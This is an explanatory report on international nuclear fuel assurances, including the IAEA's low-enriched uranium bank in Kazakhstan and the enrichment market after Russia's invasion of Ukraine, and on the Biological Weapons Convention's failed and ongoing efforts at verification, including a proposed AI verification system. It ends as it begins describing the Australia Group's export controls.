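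Conditions on fuel, such as the American consent rights over reprocessing, apply even to countries that already have nuclear weapons. For example, Russia supplies the fuel for a new type of reactor in China that can produce plutonium suitable for weapons, but the supply terms bar China from using that plutonium for military purposes (Zhang, 2026). The United States faces a similar restriction at its only commercial enrichment plant, which belongs to Urenco, so it has hired an American company, BWXT, to develop a source of "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium free of any peaceful-use promise to a foreign supplier.

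### From a demand to give up enrichment to a bank without one

In February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, President Bush proposed that the main suppliers guarantee fuel at a reasonable price to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The suppliers would also refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Six governments, including the US and Russia, took a similar idea to the IAEA in 2006.

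That September the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity led by the former senator Sam Nunn, offered $50 million towards a stock of enriched uranium that the IAEA would own. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, and the offer depended on governments contributing another $100 million in cash or uranium. Nunn described the stock as a reserve for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and had no enrichment plants of their own.

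Developing countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, were suspicious of the proposals, which seemed to offer them fuel in exchange for part of their right to nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would have kept their fuel plants while newcomers became permanent customers. The critics also expected a voluntary arrangement to become mandatory. This fear was reasonable, since Bush's proposal already combined the fuel guarantee with a refusal to sell the technology. They also doubted that suppliers would judge requests for fuel without political favour. The NPT had already divided its members into countries with and without nuclear weapons, and the critics expected the proposals to add a division between countries with and without fuel plants.

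Developing countries delayed the proposals when the Board of Governors discussed them in June 2009. In November the Board approved a separate Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among those voting against. On 3 December 2010 it approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

The terms had changed enough to make opposition difficult. According to the IAEA, the bank does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel plants. The IAEA owns the uranium, so no supplier can withhold it. The agency's director general checks each request against criteria that the Board fixed in advance, and keeps the Board informed. Voluntary donations pay for the bank, so it does not compete with technical aid for the agency's regular budget. The bank must also avoid distorting the commercial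 market, which protects existing sellers.

Bush had proposed guaranteeing fuel to countries that gave up enrichment. Dropping that condition made the bank acceptable, but it also means a country can qualify for the bank's uranium while building an enrichment plant. The bank can influence a country's decision about enrichment only by making that country feel safer relying on imports.

### How the bank works

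Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in July 2011. It mines more uranium than any other country, and it had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory after 1991. The bank is inside the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, where staff have handled enriched uranium for decades. The IAEA signed the host agreement in 2015 and filled the bank in October and December 2019, nine years after the Board's vote. It is a small version of the store of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed in 1953.

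Donors gave about $150 million, enough to buy the uranium and cover the expected running costs until 2036. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists contributions of $50 million (about a third of the total) from NTI, a private charity; $49 million from the United States; €24.4 million from the European Union; $10 million each from Kuwait and the UAE; $5 million from Norway; and $400,000 from Kazakhstan, which also provides the site.

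The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an IAEA article by Jawerth, describes this as enough to fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Operators replace about a third of the core at a time, so the bank could keep a country's only large reactor running for about three years. It could not replace the whole market, which supplies about 440 power reactors. If all the uranium were enriched to 5%, making it would take about 656,000 SWU on Holdren's assumptions, roughly 1% of the world's yearly enrichment capacity.

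To qualify, an IAEA member must meet five conditions, according to the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get replacement uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
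- The Board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

The list does not require an Additional Protocol, although the suppliers ask for one before they sell enrichment technology. India does not qualify, because its safeguards cover only part of its programme. Iran, whose case has been before the Board for years, does not qualify either. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the bank cannot help with Iran, the country whose enrichment worries other governments most.

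If a supplier cuts a country off, the country must first look for another seller. If it finds none, it asks the IAEA for uranium, and the director general decides whether the country meets the conditions. The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before any uranium leaves the store. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them out by train. Under the agreement, the uranium can go only into fuel for a power reactor. The buyer may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees, and the usual safeguards and security rules still apply.

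The bank supplies uranium hexafluoride, the chemical form of uranium that centrifuges use, but reactors cannot burn it. A manufacturer must still turn it into fuel assemblies that fit the particular reactor and pass the national regulator's checks. A country that has lost its only supplier of assemblies would have to replace that supplier separately, which can take years.

The bank also has to move uranium out of a landlocked country whose neighbours include Russia and China. The IAEA signed transit agreements with both. The first consignment took more than four weeks to travel from France by truck, ship and Russian railway. The Kazakh company Kazatomprom supplied the second, which a Russian plant had enriched. If Russia cut off a customer's fuel, the customer might therefore have to turn to a reserve that depends partly on Russia.

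The bank remains untested, as the Ulba plant has reported no requests since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This does not prove failure, because a reserve of last resort can serve its purpose without being used. But commercial buyers also keep large stocks of their own, which leaves them little use for a bank. By the EIA's figures, American reactor operators held 118 million pounds of uranium in various stages of processing at the end of 2025, nearly three times what they loaded into reactors that year.

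### Other reserves, and the Bushehr contract

Russia, the United States and the UK also have their own arrangements for supplying fuel to foreign buyers in an emergency. Russia keeps about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, for countries that the IAEA nominates. Russia paid for the uranium and its storage, and agreed in advance to allow its export. The United States made its reserve of about 230 tonnes by diluting highly enriched uranium left over from its weapons programme. A foreign buyer would need US government approval. The UK has no stockpile but promises not to interrupt its enrichment companies' contracts for political reasons.

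| Arrangement | Who controls the uranium | Size | Refuellings of a large reactor, at 30 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | IAEA | 90 tonnes | 3 |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, at the IAEA's request | About 120 tonnes | 4 |
| American reserve | United States | About 230 tonnes | 7 to 8 |

The two national reserves hold more uranium than the IAEA's bank, but access to them depends on the goodwill of governments that a customer may have quarrelled with. The bank was meant to avoid this dependence.

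Russia also set up an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in 2007. Other countries can buy shares in it and receive some of the enriched uranium without getting access to the technology. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine joined. From 2012 the centre supplied Ukraine with 60,000 SWU a year, less than half of what one large reactor needs. Ukraine's share in the centre did not stop Russia from later invading the country and occupying its largest nuclear power station.

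The Bushehr contract goes further than any reserve because it covers used fuel as well as supply. German companies began building the Iranian power station in the 1970s, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. In February 2005 Russia and Iran agreed that Russia would supply the fuel and Iran would send it back after use. The return matters because a reactor of this size produces more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its used fuel, at least 25 significant quantities. If the used fuel leaves the country, Iran has nothing from Bushehr to reprocess.

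Russia held up the first fuel in 2007, during a dispute over late payments, and delivered it that December. President Bush welcomed the shipment and argued that Iran no longer needed to learn to enrich. Iran already had centrifuges running at Natanz and kept adding more. Whatever Russia's motive, the delay had given Iranian officials an example of how a supplier can apply pressure.

### The market after the invasion of Ukraine

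Fuel guarantees were designed to protect buyers whose seller cuts them off. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many buyers wanted to stop buying from Russia, the biggest seller, but found it hard. Prices for enrichment, and for converting uranium into gas before enrichment, almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, according to a policy paper on EU Monitor.

In May 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, though the government can grant exceptions, in limited amounts, until the end of 2027. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its own exports to the United States, also with exceptions. Even so, American operators bought about 3.28 million SWU from Russia in 2025, almost 26% of their purchases, up from 17% a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), a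 summary of a Bloomberg report. Enrichment inside the United States provided 23%.

Urenco gained the most from the shift. *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom* (Digges, 2026) reports an estimate by the environmental group Bellona that Urenco meets about 70% of American demand. The EIA's figures for reactor operators' purchases suggest a share of no more than about 56%, even if Urenco made everything that did not come from Russia or France. On either figure, the United States is replacing much of its reliance on Russia with reliance on one European company.

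Europe has moved away from Russian nuclear fuel unevenly. Russia's share of the European Union's enrichment purchases fell from 23.6% in 2024 to 22.6% in 2025, but the amount rose from 2.45 to 2.735 million SWU, partly because utilities were building up stocks, according to S&P Global. Fuel assemblies for Russian-designed reactors are harder to replace. By the end of 2025 every EU operator of such reactors had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. Even so, Slovakia's newest reactor will start on Russian fuel while Westinghouse and Framatome complete the licensing of a replacement. The IAEA's bank could not have shortened that wait, because it holds enriched uranium and Slovakia lacked a licensed alternative to the Russian assemblies.

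Enrichment capacity is growing slowly in the United States and France. Urenco is adding 0.7 million SWU a year at its plant in New Mexico, about a fifth of what American operators bought from Russia in 2025. A further 2.1 million SWU of annual capacity will start production in 2032 and reach full output by 2036, according to *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) by IPFM, an international group of experts on weapons materials. Orano expects to begin adding 2.5 million in France in 2028. China is adding capacity faster. Zhang estimates that its three main sites can produce about 11 million SWU a year, and three new plants due to start from late 2026 could add another 4.5 to 6 million. China needs most of this for its own reactors, but any surplus would give buyers another supplier.

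Some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to almost 20%, which the industry calls high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Russia was long its only commercial source. In the United States, the company Centrus has made it with 16 centrifuges that can produce about 900 kilograms a year. Under a $900 million government order, Centrus plans to make 12 tonnes a year, with the first new capacity in 2029. Urenco plans to make up to 27 tonnes a year in Britain from 2031.

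HALEU is legally low-enriched uranium, so under its safeguards the IAEA aims to detect a loss within 12 months, as with ordinary fuel, even though about 90% of the enrichment work for a bomb has already been done. A year's output from the planned Centrus plant would be about 32 significant quantities. The IAEA's bank stocks only ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to below 5%, so a country that buys a reactor fueled by HALEU would have no international reserve. If such reactors spread while only two or three companies can fuel them, the argument for national enrichment plants will get stronger.

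### Has assured fuel led any country to give up enrichment?

The UAE gave the uranium bank $10 million, but the bank played no visible part in its decision to renounce enrichment. The UAE is still the best candidate for a country that the bank influenced. It made its promise in 2009, a year before the Board approved the bank and ten years before the first uranium arrived. It wanted American approval for its nuclear programme, and that approval depended on the promise. It also gave up little, because it could buy fuel from several companies. In 2012 it signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers in several countries to fuel its reactors for 15 years.

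Most countries with reactors do not make their own fuel, as Miller's count showed. This fits the theory, since the market has supplied them reliably for decades, but it also fits simpler explanations. Enrichment is expensive, suppliers are reluctant to share the technology, and many of these governments never wanted a bomb. No country is known to have cancelled an enrichment plant because of a fuel bank.

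Some countries still build or seek enrichment plants even though they can buy enriched uranium on the market. Brazil aims to meet all the enrichment needs of its Angra power station domestically by 2037. Japan is installing new centrifuges at Rokkasho after years of delay. In November 2025 South Korea, which has a large reactor fleet and imports its enriched uranium, won American support for a process leading to civilian enrichment. Saudi Arabia wants to enrich before it has a single power reactor. Their reasons include industrial ambition, national pride and, in some cases, the wish to have a weapons option. A guaranteed fuel supply addresses none of these, but it does address the fear of being cut off, which became more reasonable after 2022.

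Iran shows the limits of fuel guarantees most clearly. In the 1970s it bought a share in Eurodif, a company that ran a large enrichment plant in France, which entitled it to some of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France quarrelled over the contract and the money, and Iran never received the uranium. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign promises of fuel are worthless. Russia has since fuelled Iran's Bushehr reactor for more than a decade, but Iran kept enriching uranium until the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its working plants. This suggests that fear of losing supplies was never its only motive for enrichment.

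In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Bloomberg that the United States could supply Iran with nuclear fuel from abroad if it gave up enrichment. Two weeks later Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said that Washington had already offered to sell Iran uranium for a civilian programme and that Tehran had refused, according to *Waltz* (2026), a report in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje. Iran's refusal is a poor test of fuel guarantees in general, because the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites twice in the previous 16 months. An offer from the IAEA's bank would have been easier to trust, but Iran could not qualify for one.

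In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium under a wider agreement. The country already stores uranium for the IAEA, which would help, but guarding material that another country has given up is a different job from keeping a reserve for others to buy.

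## The Biological Weapons Convention and the attempts to add inspections

Kazakhstan inherited from the Soviet Union both nuclear weapons and a factory at Stepnogorsk, in the north of the country, for growing anthrax bacteria by the tonne for use in weapons. The Soviet Union built the factory in the 1980s, years after it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and promised never to make biological weapons. The BWC had no inspectors then and still has none.

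### What the convention forbids and promises

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies were less willing to give up. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, and the BWC opened for signature in April 1972. By May 2025 it had 189 members and eight countries remained outside, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

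Under Article I of the BWC, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to deliver them. The article does not list forbidden organisms. A vaccine factory may grow anthrax bacteria by the litre, but an army that keeps a much smaller amount for filling shells breaks the treaty. Because of this purpose-based rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, the ban already covered genetically engineered organisms when scientists first made them, and it has not needed amendment since.

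The same wording makes a breach hard to prove. Finding a tank of anthrax bacteria is not enough, because the owner may have a legitimate use for it. Defensive research is the hardest case, because a government may lawfully grow a dangerous agent to test its vaccines and masks, and it will also learn something about attack from the tests.

Article III of the BWC forbids members to help any country make banned agents or weapons, or to pass them to "any recipient whatsoever", including companies and terrorist groups. This rule binds every member, unlike its counterpart in Article I of the NPT. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, including in private laboratories. The treaty therefore restricts terrorists mainly through national laws, which some members have never passed or lack the money to enforce.

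A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V of the BWC, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Cuba requested consultations in 1997 after accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest over the island, but the other members could not agree on what the evidence showed. Russia used both articles in 2022 to make accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but convinced few other members. Only China voted with Russia for a Security Council investigation.

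Article X of the BWC is the counterpart of Article IV of the NPT. Members commit to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each member decides for itself what this covers and what counts as compliance, since no later agreement has spelled it out.

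| | NPT | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may keep the weapons | Five countries, for now (Articles II and IX) | Nobody (Article I) |
| Disarmament | Negotiations in good faith, with no deadline (Article VI) | Members had to destroy or convert their stocks within nine months (Article II) |
| Checks | IAEA safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states (Article III) | None, apart from consultations (Article V) and complaints to the Security Council (Article VI) |
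| Peaceful exchange | Article IV | Article X |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice (Article X) | Three months' notice (Article XIII) |

The NPT and the BWC lead to different disputes because the NPT lets some members keep nuclear weapons, while the BWC bans biological weapons for every member. No group of BWC members therefore owes the others compensation for giving up the weapons, and Article X, which promises cooperation on peaceful uses of biology, does little to explain why countries accept the ban. Article X has mattered much more when some members have asked the others to accept inspections too, because developing countries have then been able to demand something in return.

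### The Soviet programme

The negotiators of 1972 left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them on its territory, and partly because American officials thought the weapons had little military value and that nobody could verify a ban. The Soviet government valued the weapons more highly, and around 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation of civilian-looking pharmaceutical institutes and factories that did weapons work alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, put its staff at more than 30,000. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side could reliably check.

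An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed infected meat, which was possible because livestock can get anthrax. American intelligence suspected a leak from an army laboratory in the city, and in 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. It did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to defend the meat explanation, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

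Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate on site. In 1992 and 1993 his team visited the city and worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the army laboratory. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on 2 April, and livestock had died further along it, up to 50 kilometres away. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

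An early visit with access to the hospitals could probably have settled the question within weeks. Checking the laboratory's stocks would have been useless, because microbes multiply and nobody could notice a missing gram.

Outsiders learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites. The team saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for civilian work, but Soviet officials denied any weapons work and kept some rooms closed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and ordered an end to the programme.

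In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Western experts visited several civilian institutes in Russia, and Russian experts visited sites in the West, including plants of the American drug company Pfizer. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

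A violation this large, lasting almost two decades, is a strong argument for adding inspectors to the BWC. The visits give less reason to think that inspectors would have succeeded. A defector had told the specialists where to look, and the programme had thousands of people working in large buildings, yet the specialists could not prove their case against flat denials.

### Twenty-one measures and 17 missing tonnes

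In 1991 the members of the BWC asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether checking compliance was technically possible. The group reported on 21 measures in September 1993. Some needed access to a site, such as interviews, sampling and audits, while others could be done from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific papers. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some would strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, governments have not examined the technical side as thoroughly since.

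None of the 21 measures could account for microbes as the IAEA accounts for uranium, but UN inspectors in Iraq found a partial substitute. The Security Council's 1991 disarmament order covered biological as well as nuclear weapons, and Iraq at first denied having produced any biological weapons. The inspectors could not count bacteria that no longer existed, so they tracked growth medium, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, mostly in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. About 17 tonnes were missing.

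Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. The episode shows that accounting can expose a large biological programme. But these inspectors had sweeping powers over a defeated country, and they were lucky that Iraq had bought so much from abroad. Negotiators working on a treaty for all countries could not count on either advantage.

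### The draft protocol of 1995 to 2001

A conference of BWC members decided in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and an Ad Hoc Group began work on it in January 1995 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The draft still contained many disputed passages in March 2001, so Tóth circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. The protocol would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors.

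| Measure | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Each member reports its defensive programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants, and certain other sites that grow microbes or work with listed agents |
| Random visits | Inspectors choose declared sites by lot, give advance notice and make a short visit, and the host controls what they see |
| Clarification | Members ask about a doubtful or missing declaration, and a visit can follow if the answers do not satisfy them |
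| Investigations | A member asks for inspectors to examine a suspected attack or a suspected weapons site |

The random visits were meant to keep declarations accurate, and nobody expected them to detect a weapons programme. Guthrie makes the same case for them today. A government that knows inspectors may come has a reason to report accurately, and its officials have to learn what their own laboratories are doing.

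Investigations of suspected sites, which diplomats call challenge inspections, were the strongest measure and the hardest to agree on. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand one at any site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. Tóth's text instead required a majority of the council to approve an investigation of a suspected biological facility, so an accused government with enough allies could prevent one.

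Several developing countries, among them Iran, China, India and Pakistan, argued that a country that accepted and passed inspections should be able to buy equipment and cultures freely, as Article X of the BWC promised. Western exporters were refusing some of these sales under controls they coordinated through the Australia Group. The developing countries wanted the protocol to end such controls between members, or at least to let a buyer challenge a refusal before an international body.

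The exporters replied that Article III of the BWC obliges them not to supply weapons programmes, and that they could not hand that judgement to a committee. Both sides relied on the treaty. Tóth offered consultations on transfers and a committee to promote cooperation, but left each government free to decide on its own exports. This did not fully satisfy either side. The dispute resembled the one over enrichment under the NPT, except that the exporters could not cite any buyer's special status, since everybody had accepted the same ban.

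Drug and biotechnology companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A company's most valuable secret is often a microbe, such as the strain that makes an antibiotic, along with the recipe for growing it. A visitor who took a few cells could grow the strain. PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, accepted investigations of specific accusations but opposed routine visits, and the Russian tour of Pfizer's plants had not reassured its members. Companies also feared that the public would see any visit as a sign of guilt.

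Britain and several other countries ran practice inspections to test fears that inspectors would expose secrets. They found that a host could protect them by covering equipment, limiting samples and choosing which records to show. But a government violating the treaty could use the same methods to hide the evidence.

### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support Tóth's text and that no redrafting would fix it. His main objection was that the text would not catch cheats, because a government could leave a secret laboratory off its declaration or clean up a declared one before inspectors arrived. A good report from the inspectors would then make other countries less suspicious of that government.

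Mahley also argued that the protocol would harm countries that obeyed it. Declarations and visits could reveal to an enemy which diseases American defences were not ready for, and could expose companies' secrets. The administration feared that the developing countries' demands would weaken export controls, which it considered more useful than the protocol.

The European Union and many other members had wanted to finish the negotiations using Tóth's text. Supporters of the text replied that no inspection system detects everything, and that the purpose was to make cheating harder and riskier. A country that cheated could not safely use its declared factories, so it would need secret ones with separate staff and supplies, any of which could expose it. Critics of the American position also noted that American negotiators had pressed for limits on visits and declarations, and that the United States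 was now rejecting the result as too weak.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed some of the secret defensive work that the United States did not want to declare. In one project, the Pentagon had built a small plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether it could produce a germ weapon without attracting attention. Its staff made only harmless bacteria, and nobody noticed the plant. In another, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet without filling it with a live agent. The Nevada plant supported Mahley's claim that inspectors would miss small programmes, but the bomblet strengthened his opponents' case, because Article I of the BWC bans weapons designed to deliver germs and makes no exception for defensive research.

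The United States was responsible for ending the talks, but the protocol might have failed anyway. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the final stage, later recalled that members still disagreed widely on many fundamental issues, according to CBW Events. Because the group worked by consensus, one refusal was enough to stop it, and countries with doubts never had to declare them. At the BWC's review conference that December, American officials proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference had to break off for a year, and the Ad Hoc Group has not met since.

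The protocol would probably have made another Biopreparat much harder to run, because its operators would have had to declare factories of that size or keep them completely hidden. It would have achieved little against something like the Nevada plant. Mahley was right about that, but he was holding the protocol to a standard that the IAEA had not met in Iraq before 1991. The better objection is that biological inspectors would often have had to rely on opinion, without the measurements that IAEA inspectors can collect.

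### Voluntary reports instead of inspections

Later American governments did not return to the protocol. President Barack Obama's strategy also left it out, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009). The convention's members met every year to discuss subjects such as laboratory security and national laws, but avoided verification.

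The BWC's only regular source of information is a set of annual reports called confidence-building measures, which members introduced in 1986. Governments fill in forms about their high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. By December 2025, 117 members had sent in forms for that year, a record for the sixth year running but only about three-fifths of the membership. Members do not agree on whether the reports are compulsory, some governments do not publish theirs, and nobody checks the reports. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes their quality as uneven.

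A small support unit in Geneva collects the forms and organises the meetings. Based on Guthrie's figures, the BWC's entire yearly budget is about $2 million. Some experts would accept a measure between voluntary forms and inspections. NTI, the charity behind the uranium bank, suggests an assessment modelled on the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, in which a country invites foreign experts to review how well it could handle an epidemic. This could reveal weak laws and badly run laboratories in countries that want help, but a country with a secret programme would decline the invitation or hide the programme from the experts.

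### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the effort to the Covid-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

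The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. When BWC members met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no paper on the idea. It instead held a lunchtime event, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a discussion topic.

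The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect an attack early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These uses would help countries carry out the convention at home, but they would not show whether another country was breaking it. When he turned to verification at the end, DiNanno called for new thinking but did not mention AI. The Trench concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind.

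An AI system could search scientific papers, company records, shipping data and satellite images faster than human analysts, and might notice discrepancies like Iraq's missing growth medium. But the BWC supplies almost none of the data it would need, and a government with a secret laboratory would not publish its results or declare its purchases. Even perfect data on equipment would not show what it was for, which is why some specialists think true verification of the BWC may be impossible. Without access to sites, a suspicious pattern would lead only to an accusation and a denial, as happened over Sverdlovsk.

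Members would also have to trust the system. CBW Events asks whether governments would let the system learn from classified information that others might then extract, and whether anyone would accept a finding it could not explain. A country accused by American software could easily dismiss the accusation because of the software's origin. The IAEA deals with this problem by letting a country check the evidence against its own records and measurements.

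Fluegel, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that AI cannot close the gap but thinks the critics missed the political opportunity. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), he urged BWC members to offer Trump a project he would like, such as giving poorer countries American AI tools for medical research and for their annual reports. The United States would be exporting its technology while carrying out Article X of the BWC. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already closing, and the American position in the negotiations since then suggests he was right to worry.

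### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The BWC's 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. It set up a working group, open to all members, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention in seven areas, including cooperation, annual reports, national laws and compliance. The group must report to the next review conference, in 2027. Meyer, the Brazilian who had seen the protocol fail, became the group's chairman in 2024.

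The group's draft report contains no inspection system. It would create three bodies:

- A scientific mechanism would advise members on new discoveries that affect the treaty.
- A cooperation mechanism would organise help for developing countries under Article X of the BWC, with a fund for projects.
- Another working group would discuss compliance and verification for up to 20 days a year, including "possible legally-binding measures".

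The first two have become a package because Western countries mainly want the scientific advice, developing countries mainly want the cooperation, and neither side will agree to one without the other. This repeats the exchange of access for restraint on a much smaller scale. Extra meetings, staff and projects might raise the yearly cost to two or three times the present budget, which would still be only a few million dollars.

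Russia and Iran have objected most often. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early, at a special conference. A year later it raised objections about outside observers, and the annual meeting of members, scheduled for three days, closed on the first. Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States had bombed, submitted a paper in 2026 on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. China, by contrast, says it wants a legally binding protocol with verification.

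At the session of 17 to 21 August 2026, delegations began by reopening passages that their own colleagues had already accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent everybody home early on the first day to "think about if they want to be serious". Small groups then made better progress. By the end, members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage overstates the progress, because the remainder included the hardest questions and no part of the text is final until members adopt the whole.

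The oldest of these questions, export controls, had also divided the Ad Hoc Group. Importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals of export licences, which some of them regard as a form of economic sanction, while exporting countries insisted on deciding for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested at the session. Members did agree on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after rewriting it to repeat a compromise from earlier review conferences.

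Verification caused less argument because members had put off the difficult choices. Eleven months after Trump's speech, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". India wanted any future arrangement to treat all members equally, which would be impossible under the NPT but should be easy under the BWC. The United States also objected to letting the cooperation fund accept contributions from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, although every other delegation that spoke was in favour. The Netherlands warned that if the EU could not pay, it probably would not pay separately either.

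Members also disagreed about whether the new bodies should decide everything by consensus. Some feared this would give every country a veto, as it had in 2001. Guthrie observes that the delegations most attached to consensus include those that have recently blocked it.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to talk privately of moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That treaty has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, so the argument over cooperation would not arise. But it does not ban making or keeping the weapons, so its members would have no basis for inspecting a factory, though they could organise investigations of attacks.

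The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He reminded them that the convention had no permanent scientific body, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. If members agree, the 2027 conference can set up the scientific body and the cooperation mechanism and begin talks on verification. CBW Events estimates that even if members started negotiating a new legal agreement immediately, an organisation to carry it out would be at least a decade away.

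## The Australia Group and export controls on biological items

The export controls that divide the BWC's members come largely from the Australia Group. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on which chemical and biological goods their exporters may sell abroad only with a government licence. The group is not based on a treaty and decides by consensus. Australia permanently provides its chair and small secretariat. Because the BWC has no inspectors, licence applications are one of the few ways governments routinely see what laboratories in other countries are buying.

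The group grew out of the Iran-Iraq war. In early 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons and bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several exporting countries restricted the chemicals, but their rules differed, and buyers tried to get around them. At Australia's suggestion, officials from 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

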